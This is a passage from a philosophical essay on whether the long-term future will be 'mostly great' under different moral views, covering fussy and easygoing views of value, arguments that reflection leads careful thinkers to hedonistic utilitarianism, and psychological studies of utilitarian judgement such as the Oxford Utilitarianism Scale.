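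In their toy model, each factor gets a random score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and a future's value is the product of its scores. With five factors, the average score is 0.5, but the expected product is 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, while one at the 99.9th has a value of 0.48. So even a future in the top quarter may have only about 7 per cent of the value of an excellent one.

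The model also assumes that the scores are independent. With eight independent factors, the chance that the product is above 0.5 is less than one in a million. If a civilisation instead gets the same random score on all eight, because its wisdom or carelessness affects everything it does, the chance rises to about 8 per cent. Real civilisations are presumably somewhere in between.

Multiplication also makes sense only for errors that affect every place. Total utilitarians add up the value of different places, so if half the galaxies contain blissful minds and the other half unconscious machines, the future is worth half the maximum. A civilisation that makes different mistakes in different places will do better than one that makes the same mistake everywhere.

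### Views that are hard to satisfy

Suppose humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if, by its standards, a mostly-great future is then very unlikely (less than 1 per cent, say). The more likely such a future is, the more easygoing the view. They argue that nearly all plausible views are fussy.

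On the total view, value has no upper limit and is linear in resources, so twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If they made perfect use of the Milky Way and left the others empty, they would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. They could fill every galaxy with happy people and still lose most of the value if the best uses of resources are far better than typical ones, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is probably true. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt he meant it literally. They also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

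This is thin evidence, because people's ratings of remembered experiences don't measure how much pleasure different kinds of mind could get from the same amount of energy. Moorhouse and MacAskill could reply that the respondents all had similar brains, and that stranger minds might differ far more. That is possible, but nobody has measured how much such minds differ.

Someone could try to avoid fussiness by putting a ceiling on value, so that extra happy lives matter less and less as the total grows. Whether this works depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, she has to count all the alien civilisations that probably exist, and humanity can then change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, the value curve is almost a straight line, so she would value resources much as a total utilitarian would.

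If the ceiling applies only to the difference that humanity makes, she has to decide how to combine good and bad. One option is to give each its own ceiling, so that *V* = *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*), where *g* is the amount of good, *b* is the amount of bad, and *f* rises towards a maximum of 1. Suppose that one happy star system is enough to reach *f* = 0.5. A civilisation that fills the reachable universe with happiness then scores almost 1 for its goods. But if just one part in 10²² of that civilisation is miserable, its misery adds up to about one star system's worth and lowers *V* by 0.5. The future then scores only about 0.5 and fails to be mostly great, even though the suffering would be too rare for a census to detect.

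The other option is to subtract the bad from the good first, so that *V* = *f*(*g* − *b*). The misery then makes hardly any difference, and the score stays close to 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this view is easygoing, but they find it implausible. A million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of equally intense misery would together score zero, yet adding a single happy star system would raise the score to 0.5 and make the whole future mostly great. They also worry that if the value of bad futures has no matching lower limit, even a small risk of an enormous catastrophe could make someone with this view favour extinction.

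### When utilitarians disagree

A future that one utilitarian considers ideal can have little value to another. Hedonists and preference utilitarians seldom disagree about charity today, because money, health and education tend to make people happier and also help them get what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this agreement to end when engineers can design minds from scratch, as in the last two rows of the table. Similarly, people who value knowledge, friendship and autonomy as well as happiness might see a universe of "happiness machines" as a nearly total loss, while a hedonist might see a universe of rich and eventful lives as a huge waste of energy.

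Two people can agree completely about wellbeing but disagree about population. On a critical-level view, a life makes a population better only if the life's wellbeing is above some positive level *c*, and makes it worse if the life's wellbeing is below *c*. The value of the population is Σᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *c*), where *w*ᵢ is the wellbeing in life *i*. Of the two populations from the first section, one has ten billion people at level 8 and the other has a hundred billion at level 1. A total utilitarian prefers the larger one, by 100 billion to 80 billion. With a critical level of 2, the smaller population is worth 60 billion (10 billion × 6) and the larger one is worth minus 100 billion (100 billion × −1).

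If those were the only two options and the critical-level theorist chose, the total utilitarian would still get 80 per cent of what she wanted. If the total utilitarian chose, the critical-level theorist would get something worse than an empty universe. So *t* can be high in one direction and negative in the other. The length of lives also matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a civilisation might run huge numbers of happy digital minds for one short task each and then switch them off. If none of these lives reaches the critical level, each one makes the world worse on the critical-level view.

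Different weights on suffering can have the same lopsided effect. Suppose one future has 1,000 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and another has 900 units of happiness and no suffering. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally scores the futures at 980 and 900 and chooses the first. Someone who gives suffering a hundred times as much weight scores them at −1,000 and 900 and chooses the second. The second person would hate the first person's choice, but the first would lose only 8 per cent of the value he could have had if the second person chose. Carlsmith gives the more extreme example of classical utilitarians, who want as much bliss as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering and would consider an empty universe ideal. People in the two groups often read the same blogs and think in much the same way.

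Hedonists who agree about populations and suffering could still have slightly different ideas of the best pleasure. Carlsmith asks what would stop classical utilitarians from splitting into groups over such differences, each wanting to fill the universe with its own kind of hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible). The proof above gives a partial answer. If each group values the other's hedonium nearly as much as its own, neither loses much, however powerful the other becomes. But if one group fills the universe with hedonium that feels nothing according to the other group's theory of consciousness, the other group loses everything. This could happen even if the groups agree about what matters and disagree only about where it occurs.

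### Can the values be both scope-sensitive and forgiving?

The best argument for an easygoing view compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On a linear view, the gamble is vastly better. Most people would find that absurd, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this is a reason to consider a ceiling on value. They reject the easygoing kind of ceiling mainly because it has strange implications of its own, such as the single star system that rescues two million galaxies. I don't think that settles the matter, because every option has strange implications, and a reader could reasonably find the gamble the hardest to accept.

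But a ceiling on value doesn't help someone who wants to remain scope-sensitive. If one happy star system brings total value halfway to the ceiling, all the others in the reachable universe can together add no more than the first one did. This view is similar to that of the man who stops caring about happy lives after the first ten billion.

Scope-sensitivity also leaves open how much better the best lives are than ordinary happy ones. Suppose an ordinary happy mind gets 60 per cent as much pleasure from a unit of energy as the best possible mind does. Successors who filled the universe with ordinary happy minds would then achieve 60 per cent of the value of the best outcome, even on a strictly linear view. So "utilitarian-ish" values can be both scope-sensitive and tolerant of error, as long as the successors also want to use most of the available resources and different designs produce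 similar amounts of pleasure.

We don't know whether different designs of mind produce similar amounts of pleasure, and that uncertainty favours the fussy side. Suppose you think there is a 90 per cent chance that ordinary minds achieve 60 per cent of the maximum, and a 10 per cent chance that the best minds are a thousand times better. If an ordinary mind's pleasure is worth 1, the best mind's is worth 1.67 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, so its expected value is about 101.5. Filling the universe with ordinary minds would achieve about 1 per cent of that. The probability-weighted average of the two percentages is 54, but a utilitarian who maximizes expected value cares about the amounts.

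A similar problem affects people who are unsure which moral view is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides her confidence equally between a view with no limits on value, a view with both a ceiling and a floor, and a view with only a ceiling. The common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the first and 0.8 on each of the others. The average is 0.53, which would make it mostly great, but this average treats the best feasible future as equally important on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method should have responded by cutting the unlimited view's influence on choices between options of a fixed size by a factor of more than a billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that is absurd and prefer methods that give the unlimited view more influence, though they call comparisons between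 moral views "very thorny" and don't insist on a conclusion.

Even with a low *t*, the future could be extremely good. On the total view, one per cent of the best outcome is worth as much as 200 million perfectly used galaxies, which is far more than all the happiness there has been on Earth. A total utilitarian could be delighted with that and still think it worth great effort to raise the figure to 2 per cent. But if the error concerns suffering and *t* is negative, the result gets worse as her successors reach more galaxies.

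## Do arguments about value lead every careful thinker to care about experience?

Cosmopolitan utilitarian values would be very likely to persist if good reasoning led to them from any starting point. People who lost the values could work them out again, and so could any aliens or machines that took over from people. Several philosophers have defended parts of an argument for this. Put together, it goes:

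1. Anyone who feels pleasure can tell, by attending to it, that it is good. Anyone in pain can tell that the pain is bad.
2. People have no comparably reliable way to learn that anything else is good for its own sake.
3. Pleasure is good because of how it feels, not because of who feels it, so everyone's pleasure counts equally.
4. Someone who sees all this clearly will want there to be much pleasure and little pain, whoever has it.

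Anyone who accepts all of these claims is a cosmopolitan utilitarian, give or take some details about how to add up experiences.

### Does introspection show value, or only liking?

Sinhababu's *The epistemic argument for hedonism* begins with moral disagreement. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors, and Homer treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu thinks such cases show that people disagree about the most basic moral questions. He assumes that these questions have objective answers, so at least one side in each dispute is wrong. He infers from this widespread error that our usual ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable, and concludes that we should give up the beliefs that depend on them.

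Sinhababu makes an exception for introspection, because people are good at telling what their own experiences are like. He argues that someone who is enjoying herself can tell that the enjoyment is good, just as someone looking at a lemon can tell that the yellow is bright. When he doubts this, he eats or drinks something pleasant and becomes convinced again. Some people think that certain pleasures, such as sexual ones, are bad, but he puts this down to guilt or disgust, which he doesn't consider reliable.

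Another defence of the claim defines goodness as the way pleasure feels. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Rawlette imagines a scientist listing all the qualities of human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain, which the scientist can describe only by calling one good and the other bad. Rawlette thinks we get our whole idea of intrinsic value (the value something has apart from its effects) from these two qualities.

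The standard objection comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who observed that "Is pleasure good?" seems to be a real question in a way that "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses. A pleasure can have terrible effects, so we can sensibly ask whether it is good overall. But if someone insisted that pleasant feelings were intrinsically bad in every way, we would suspect that they meant something else by "pleasant".

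The philosopher Sharon Street argues instead that pain is bad because we unreflectively take the sensation as a reason to make it stop. Rawlette answers that some patients, after morphine or a lobotomy, still feel the sensation of pain but no longer find it bad. She thinks they have lost a felt quality, while Street could say they have lost this attitude towards the sensation. Rawlette adds that people sometimes pull away from harm by reflex without feeling any pain, and that newborn babies feel pain though they can't plan to avoid it. So the badness of pain is neither avoidance behaviour nor planning. But a baby can mind something without planning anything, and these observations fit both accounts about equally well.

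Carlsmith is willing to grant that pleasure has a distinctive feel, and even that we know this feel unusually directly. He objects that the argument uses "good" in two senses. He imagines a conversation with a nihilist, someone who thinks that nothing matters. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good and that she couldn't be mistaken about this, but she still denies that anyone has a reason to bring pleasure about. If she is wrong, her mistake isn't about what pleasure feels like.

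A hedonist might reply that goodness is a further fact about pleasure, beyond anything in the natural world. Carlsmith asks how she could know this. If goodness belonged to eating bricks instead, her brain would work just as it does now, and she would be equally sure about pleasure. She could claim that introspection detects the further fact as well as the feeling, but that is much bolder than claiming that we know what our experiences are like. Carlsmith notes that it also plausibly makes predictions about the moral views of aliens and superintelligent machines, though nobody can check them yet.

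If the hedonist instead follows Rawlette and defines goodness as pleasantness, then we do observe goodness all the time. But the argument then depends on that definition, which we can't confirm by feeling pleasure. Carlsmith illustrates this with Wendell, whose neighbour Phoebe has refused in the strongest terms to enter a machine that would give her slightly more pleasure than her real life does. Another man kidnaps her and puts her in it. Wendell is sure that the pleasure of his hot bath is good, and he is also sure that the kidnapper did something wrong. He can't learn from introspection alone why he should keep the first belief and drop the second.

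Carlsmith gives a good reason to doubt that introspection alone would persuade a careful thinker to value pleasure. Introspection shows her that pleasure feels good, which the nihilist already accepts. Carlsmith's argument doesn't make pleasure unimportant, and he thinks that people who scorn it are foolish.

### From my pleasure to everyone's

Sinhababu argues that a thinker who concludes that her own pleasure is good must also conclude that other people's pleasure is good. If other people had exactly her experience of lemon yellow, their experiences would be bright too. In the same way, if they had exactly her pleasure, theirs would be equally good.

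An egoist can accept the comparison. She agrees that your toothache feels as bad to you as hers does to her, just as your lemon looks as bright. But she doesn't think she has any reason to make your lemon look brighter, and she may not see why your toothache is different. Sinhababu would say that she has misunderstood what "good" means, because a state of affairs is better, other things being equal, when it contains more goodness. This reply works only if the quality she found by introspection is impartial goodness, and not merely goodness for her.

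Rawlette gives two more reasons for impartiality. When she is in pain, it seems to her that anyone who can help ought to, not only she herself. She adds that the feeling contains no reference to who should act, since children feel pain long before they have a concept of action. These are fair reports of how pain can seem, but one of her own examples suggests that pain motivates people more narrowly. The doctor Paul Brand gave leprosy patients gloves and socks with sensors that warned them when they were injuring their numb hands and feet. The patients carried on anyway. When Brand's team made the warning painful, by hurting a part of the body that still had feeling, the patients preferred to switch it off. The pain motivated them to end it, but not even to protect their own fingers.

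Rawlette's last reason concerns personal identity, and it is harder for an egoist to answer. On a view that Derek Parfit made famous, being the same person over time consists only in connections between your experiences, such as memories and intentions. Rawlette doesn't think such connections could make your headache tomorrow matter more to you than a stranger's. Parfit wrote that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that when he changed his mind about identity, the walls disappeared and other people seemed closer.

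But others could lose their belief in a deep self without adopting impartial beneficence. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, points out that an egoist can accept Parfit's view and still want her own connected series of experiences to go as well as possible. Carlsmith mentions a stranger possibility, that each momentary self should care only about its own pleasure. This view relies even less on a lasting self than ordinary egoism does, and it is very far from impartial beneficence.

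Crisp used to defend a view close to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick's "dualism of practical reason", the idea that reason supports self-interest and universal benevolence equally well. He now leans towards benevolence. He asks us to imagine one planet whose inhabitants sacrifice value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no special weight to themselves. The first group seems to him less rational than the second.

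He also defends the modest principle that, other things being equal, there is a reason to produce more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that, if two actions would cause exactly the same injustice, there is a reason to choose the one that would produce more happiness. Careful thinkers are more likely to agree on this than on anything else in the argument. But someone can accept the principle and still let rights, desert or family ties outweigh happiness whenever they conflict. Such a person might fill a galaxy with happy people only if she had no other use for it. Some careful thinkers would also reject the principle if the extra happiness came from creating more people, because they care only about those who will exist anyway.

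### Explaining away the other values

Most people believe that many things besides pleasure matter, so the argument also needs a reason to discount those beliefs. Sinhababu appeals to disagreement, while other utilitarians appeal to evolution. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the appeal to evolution with an example. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill, because it gave our ancestors whatever values helped them reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

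Some utilitarians think this argument undermines their opponents' views but not their own. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that evolution explains why we favour ourselves and our relatives, but not why anyone would believe that one individual's good matters no more than another's. They attribute that belief to our general ability to reason, which helped our ancestors survive and also lets us grasp truths that have no survival value. If they are right, other beings who reason well should tend to reach the same belief.

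Crisp replies that pure egoism passes the same test. We would expect evolution to produce creatures that care about their kin as well as themselves, so it explains strict egoism no better than strict impartiality. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, goes further, arguing that benevolence is also open to debunking.

In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) grants that impartiality might be safe from evolutionary debunking, but asks what would be left to be impartial about. Impartiality requires counting everyone's good equally, without specifying what that good is. Evolution explains hardly any belief more easily than the belief that pain is bad. Kahane quotes Street, who asks how many descendants a creature would leave if it enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking. If an evolutionary explanation undermines our loyalty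 to our families, it also undermines our conviction that suffering is bad. The views most likely to survive would be those with no obvious evolutionary use, such as the view that the best life consists of celibate communion with God. A perfectly impartial person might then want as many people as possible to live that way, whether or not they were happy.

Kahane finds that any defence of the belief that pain is bad also defends partiality. If a utilitarian says we can independently confirm by reason that pain is bad, a parent can say the same of her belief that she should put her children first. If we may rely on our strongest convictions to answer the sceptic, the parent may rely on hers too. And if we give up objective moral facts, evolution no longer discredits either belief.

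Sinhababu has a reply that the parent can't use. He argues that natural selection made introspection reliable, because creatures that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have formed useless beliefs about their surroundings. On his view, our knowledge that pleasure is good is a by-product of that reliability. Kahane responds to a version of this argument in a footnote, saying that we may have excellent access to what pain is like, but evolution could still explain why we believe that it is bad. Carlsmith found the same gap between feeling good and being worth promoting. The evolutionary argument therefore can't make up for a weakness in the introspective one, because it relies on introspection to defend the belief that pain is bad.

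People also tend to aim debunking arguments at views they already reject. Besides Kahane's argument about wellbeing, Dale and Saad list attempts to debunk egoism, retribution, favouritism towards our own species and deontological morality (on which some acts are wrong even if they would have the best consequences), all of which utilitarians would be happy to see debunked. Kahane observes that authors' opinions about which moral views evolution can explain often match their existing commitments suspiciously well.

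A less selective thinker could lose all her values. Street and the philosopher Richard Joyce have each argued that evolution undermines all our moral beliefs, at least if morality is supposed to be independent of our attitudes. Dale and Saad say we might reasonably reject an argument that would overturn so many of our beliefs. But they point out that AI systems could change their values in response to a debunking argument whether or not its assumptions are correct, and presumably people could too. For example, someone who uses debunking arguments to reject patriotism and revenge may later reject compassion in the same way.

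### Knowing the good and wanting it

Even if everyone agreed that all pleasure is good, they might not act on that belief. Sinhababu doesn't think that moral knowledge necessarily motivates people. He analyses moral concepts in terms of feelings, so that a good state of affairs is one that hope and delight represent accurately. On this view, someone could know that a stranger's happiness is good and have no wish to increase it.

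Internalists disagree. They hold that nobody can sincerely believe something is right or good without feeling at least some pull towards it. This seems to make convergence more likely, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people may prefer not to learn a moral truth if learning it would make them want to give up things they enjoy. People who dislike being lectured about their duty to give to charity may be an example. Others accept that duty and still don't give, as you would expect if internalism is false.

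Rawlette accepts that an agent that has never felt pleasure or pain might desire some things and avoid others. But she thinks it would have no idea what it means for something to be good in itself, because that idea comes from the feelings. It could still learn how humans use the word "good", much as someone blind from birth can learn that fire engines are red. It would then have to take our word for it that pleasure is good, and Sinhababu gives it a reason to doubt us, since he argues that humans disagree widely about morality and are mostly unreliable judges of it. He treats our belief that pleasure is good as the one reliable exception, but the agent couldn't check that belief by feeling pleasure itself.

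Another of Sinhababu's arguments has the same limitation. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he equates the good with whatever should please all possible moral perceivers, and argues that only pleasure fits that description. Despite the phrase "all possible", the argument doesn't apply to an agent that nothing can please, because he explains what should please a perceiver by what would make the perceiver's pleasure accurate, and such an agent has no pleasure to be accurate.

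### If there are no moral facts

Street thinks that the evolution of our values is a reason to give up moral realism. As Kahane sets out her argument, if moral facts were independent of our attitudes, our evolutionary history would leave us with no knowledge of them. But we do have some moral knowledge, so the facts can't be independent of our attitudes. Street prefers constructivism, on which the moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from the attitudes people actually have.

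On the constructivist view, creatures with a different evolutionary past could have different moral facts. Charles Darwin suggested that if humans had been like bees, mothers would have thought it their duty to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick answered that this might cast doubt on common-sense morality, but not on the abstract principle of utilitarianism, which intelligent bees could presumably discover. A constructivist has no reason to expect bees to discover it, because consistent reasoning would not lead them to utilitarianism unless something in their attitudes already led there.

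The point doesn't depend on evolution. Imagine a woman who is well informed and never contradicts herself, and whose only ultimate aim is that as many rivers as possible run in straight lines. She knows that floods hurt people, and she feels pain herself, but she minds her own pain only because it distracts her from the rivers. Philosophers call someone like her an ideally coherent eccentric. A realist can say she has overlooked a reason to care about the people downstream, but a constructivist like Street has to say she has made no mistake, because nothing in her own attitudes gives her such a reason.

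Few people, if any, think carefully and consistently without caring about experience, and the mere possibility of such a person isn't evidence of how many there will be. But if such a person is possible, careful and consistent thinking isn't enough to make someone care about experience. Whether real agents care will depend on whatever gave them their attitudes.

An anti-realist might say that what matters is her idealised values rather than her current attitudes. Her idealised values are what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts, had corrected her errors and had thought for as long as she liked. If everyone's idealised values were the same, people could converge on them even if there were no independent moral facts.

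Forethought considers this unlikely, because people can idealise their preferences in different ways. Someone doing so has to decide how to resolve conflicts among her preferences, whether to trust simple principles or her reactions to particular cases, and how far to move from her starting views. Suppose that the two sisters who disagreed about boiling lobsters have learned all the facts. One likes simple principles and concludes that pain is bad in any animal. The other trusts her reactions, and she reacts very little to lobsters. A realist could say that one sister's method is better at finding the truth, but an anti-realist can't call either method objectively correct without accepting the kind of fact she rejects.

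Even two classical utilitarians might want different kinds of hedonium. Forethought says that expecting shared human preferences to make them agree is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

That comparison is a persuasive argument against expecting exact agreement, which is what matters if small differences between values ruin an outcome. It is less persuasive against expecting loose agreement, because the sisters could easily reach different conclusions about lobsters and still both want much good experience and little bad. In the terms used earlier, the many ways to idealise are a strong reason to expect a low *t*, even among people who agree roughly, but a weaker reason to expect a low *p*, as long as the people reflecting began with some concern for others' feelings.

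### Would long reflection bring people together?

Parfit was more hopeful about agreement. He argued that versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism, long regarded as rivals, support the same principles, and he combined them in his Triple Theory. If thinkers who start from such different theories can agree, perhaps others can too. However, Parfit's account of convergence leaves out act utilitarianism, as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Point of View of the Universe* notes in passing. Agreement about which principles to follow also doesn't settle which experiences, if any, make an outcome good, so everyone could converge on a view that a hedonist rejects.

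There is more reason to hope for agreement if humans have barely begun to do philosophy. Many moral disputes depend on factual disagreements, or on mistakes that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Forethought quotes Nick Bostrom, who suggests that our most celebrated philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, only just able to do philosophy. Advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, from different starting points, each lasting millions of years. Disagreement among human philosophers so far doesn't show that no such process could reach agreement.

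Crisp, though, thinks the main theories look as far from converging now as they did a century ago. He also responds to disagreement more cautiously than Sinhababu does. He thinks a philosopher who finds that equally capable colleagues disagree with her should suspend judgement, even though her own view will still seem true to her. Cosmopolitan utilitarians who followed this advice would become less confident in their values, even without encountering a better argument.

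Forethought expects reflection to make people's views diverge. It pictures reflection as at least partly a random walk through the space of possible views. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People today may agree mainly because they have done so little moral reflection. Some of their agreement may also come from pressure to conform. In 1890, when the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the Church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

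How far a random walk separates people depends on whether anything pulls them towards the same view. Suppose each step of reflection moves a person one unit in a random direction. After *n* steps, two people who started together will typically be about √(2*n*) units apart, or 14 units after a hundred steps and 141 after ten thousand. Now suppose each step also moves them a tenth of the way towards the same view. They will then typically stay within about 3 units of each other however long they reflect, and even people who started far apart will end up about that close.

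A realist might say that the truth provides the pull, while an anti-realist might say that human nature does, since nearly all humans feel pleasure and pain and care about someone else's. If human nature is the source, aliens and AI systems might feel a different pull or none, a possibility Forethought leaves open. Neither the walking comparison nor the arithmetic shows which source to expect. And if a difference of 3 units loses most of the value, even a steady pull won't produce a high *t*.

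Optimists hope for what Forethought calls "widespread, accurate and motivational convergence", in which most people with power reach the correct view of what makes the future good and are significantly motivated by it. Forethought doubts that this will happen, even under favourable conditions, and doesn't think past moral progress is a strong reason to expect it. If moral realism is true, the correct view may seem so alien that people who learn it won't want to act on it. If anti-realism is true, there is little reason to expect everyone to reach the same view. Forethought puts more hope in trade between people who care about the good and people who don't.

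The motivation has to be a desire for the good *de dicto*, which means that someone wants whatever is best and would change her plans on learning that something else was better. Someone who wants the good *de re* wants a particular thing, such as an end to poverty, and believes that it is best, but would go on wanting it whatever she learned. People who want the good *de dicto* have a reason to look for arguments and follow them. Forethought thinks that most people don't want the good in this way and mainly want more of the things they already like.

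People might therefore have excellent moral advice available and not take it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them carry it out, rather than ones who will tell them their values are wrong. Similarly, if you wanted to buy your partner a birthday present, you would probably still buy it even if you suspected that after countless years of reflection you would see no reason to favour your partner over anyone else. Your wiser self could try to explain its reasons, but Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

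Cosmopolitan utilitarians who want good experience *de re* benefit from other people's openness to arguments about value only if those arguments favour experience. If the best arguments favoured knowledge or beauty instead, these utilitarians might do better in a world where people were harder to persuade.

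## What happens to people's utilitarian judgements when they reflect?

Since about 2000, psychologists have run many experiments on whether people make more utilitarian judgements when they think harder. Most use sacrificial dilemmas, in which you can save several people only by harming someone else. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Researchers usually count "push him" as the utilitarian answer.

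Whether someone would push a man to his death to save five others is weak evidence of whether they want the world to contain much good experience and little bad. A hired killer might push him without caring about the five, and a nurse who sends half her salary to strangers abroad might refuse.

### Willingness to harm and concern for everyone

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, built a questionnaire that treats the killer and the nurse differently. They began with 94 statements and asked eleven moral philosophers, some utilitarian and some not, how well each statement distinguished utilitarians from other people. They then gave 77 statements to 960 people online and looked for groups of statements that the same person tended to answer similarly.

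The nine statements they kept make up the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Four of them measure instrumental harm, the willingness to harm some people for the greater good. One says that you may torture an innocent person if necessary to stop a bomb from killing hundreds. The other five measure impartial beneficence and include the claims that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it, and that failing to help people is as wrong as harming them.

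These attitudes are barely related in the general public, although a utilitarian would hold both. Kahane and colleagues found that people's scores on the two parts had a correlation of 0.04 in their first sample and 0.14 in a second sample of 282 people. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rose and fell in perfect step, and 0 that neither helped to predict the other. Even at 0.14, differences in one score account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the other.

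The second sample also answered questions about their personalities and opinions, which correlated with the two scores as follows:

| Trait or answer | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy for others | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Identifying with all of humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Psychopathic traits | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Hypothetical donation to charity | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Enjoying effortful thought | 0.06 | −0.03 |

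In a sample this size, a correlation below about 0.12 could easily be chance. So people with psychopathic traits were more willing to harm some for the greater good, but not noticeably more or less impartial. The donation question asked people how much of a $100 bonus they would give to a charity working in poor countries, and only impartial beneficence predicted their answers. No money changed hands, so the question measured what people said they would give.

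Impartial beneficence is much closer to the cosmopolitan values discussed here than instrumental harm is, but it isn't the same thing. Three of the five statements are about how much a person must sacrifice, and someone could want as much happiness in the world as possible and still deny that anyone has a duty to give up a kidney. The statement about impartiality mentions only human beings. None of the five covers animals, digital minds, what happens to distant galaxies or whether it is good to create more happy people, so a person could get the maximum score without caring about any of these.

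High scores are also uncommon. On a scale from 1 to 7, 16 per cent of people in each sample averaged 5 or more for impartial beneficence, and about 5 per cent averaged that high across the whole questionnaire.

### Does thinking harder change the answers?

The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues proposed a dual-process model of moral judgement, in which a fast emotional response leads people to reject pushing the man, while slower reasoning leads them to conclude that five deaths are worse than one. If the model is right, people who reason more should accept sacrificing one person to save five more often.

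In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested this by making people reflective before they saw a dilemma. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a typical puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People who took the test before reading the dilemmas gave more utilitarian answers, and those who did better on the puzzles gave even more.

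The effect of taking the test first has not been replicated. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two failed attempts, published in 2018 and 2023. In the later attempt, people who saw the puzzles before the dilemmas were no more utilitarian than the other participants. These failures matter more than a failure to find that good puzzle-solvers are more utilitarian would, because only the experiment that varied the order of the tasks could show that reflection causes the judgements. Good puzzle-solvers might differ from other people in many other ways.

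Researchers have also tried hurrying people, making them memorise things while they decide, keeping them awake all night and printing the dilemmas in hard-to-read fonts. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) reviews this work, citing twelve papers with results that fitted the dual-process model and ten with results that didn't. This count can't settle the question, since some of the studies were much better than others, but a strong and reliable effect would probably have produced a more uneven split.

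Patil and colleagues instead compared people who reason more with people who reason less. Their eight studies, with 4,204 participants in total, used questionnaires, reasoning tasks and measures of brain anatomy. They also had to deal with an ambiguity in the dilemmas, because someone who would push the man off the bridge might care a great deal about the five people, or might not much mind harming someone.

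A technique called process dissociation separates these explanations. It adds dilemmas in which the harm does no good overall, such as killing a man to save five people from a bruise. Let *U* be the probability that weighing costs and benefits decides a person's answer. If it doesn't, let *D* be the probability that her aversion to harm does. When the harm does no good, either process makes her reject it, so she rejects it with probability

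*R*₁ = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*.

When the harm would save more people, only aversion makes her reject it, so the probability is

*R*₂ = (1 − *U*)*D*.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *U* = *R*₁ − *R*₂, and then *D* = *R*₂/(1 − *U*). Suppose Ann rejects 90 per cent of the pointless harms and 60 per cent of the useful ones. Her *U* is 0.3 and her *D* is about 0.86. Ben rejects 50 per cent and 20 per cent, so his *U* is also 0.3, but his *D* is only about 0.29. Ben accepts twice as many useful harms as Ann because he is less bothered by harm, though he gives no more weight to saving lives than she does.

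Patil and colleagues used this method in several of their studies and found that people who reason more give more weight to the benefits and are about as averse to harm as other people. This is the best evidence that reasoning and utilitarian answers go together. But the studies compare different people at one time, so they can't show that anyone would become more utilitarian by reasoning more.

The kind of reasoning matters too. In *Not all who ponder count costs*, Byrd and Conway report two studies in which people who were careful with arithmetic puzzles had stronger utilitarian tendencies, while people who were careful with logical puzzles had both stronger utilitarian and stronger deontological tendencies. Perhaps people who are careful with arithmetic pay more attention to how many people are affected, and people who are careful with logic pay more attention to whether a moral rule applies.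 If so, "reflection" is too broad a word for what the experiments test.

A more recent result goes against the dual-process model. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which people who were asked to think about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, such as rules against killing, but no more sensitive to consequences. This result deserves at least as much attention as the older ones, because thinking about your reasons is closer to real moral reflection than solving a bat-and-ball puzzle is.

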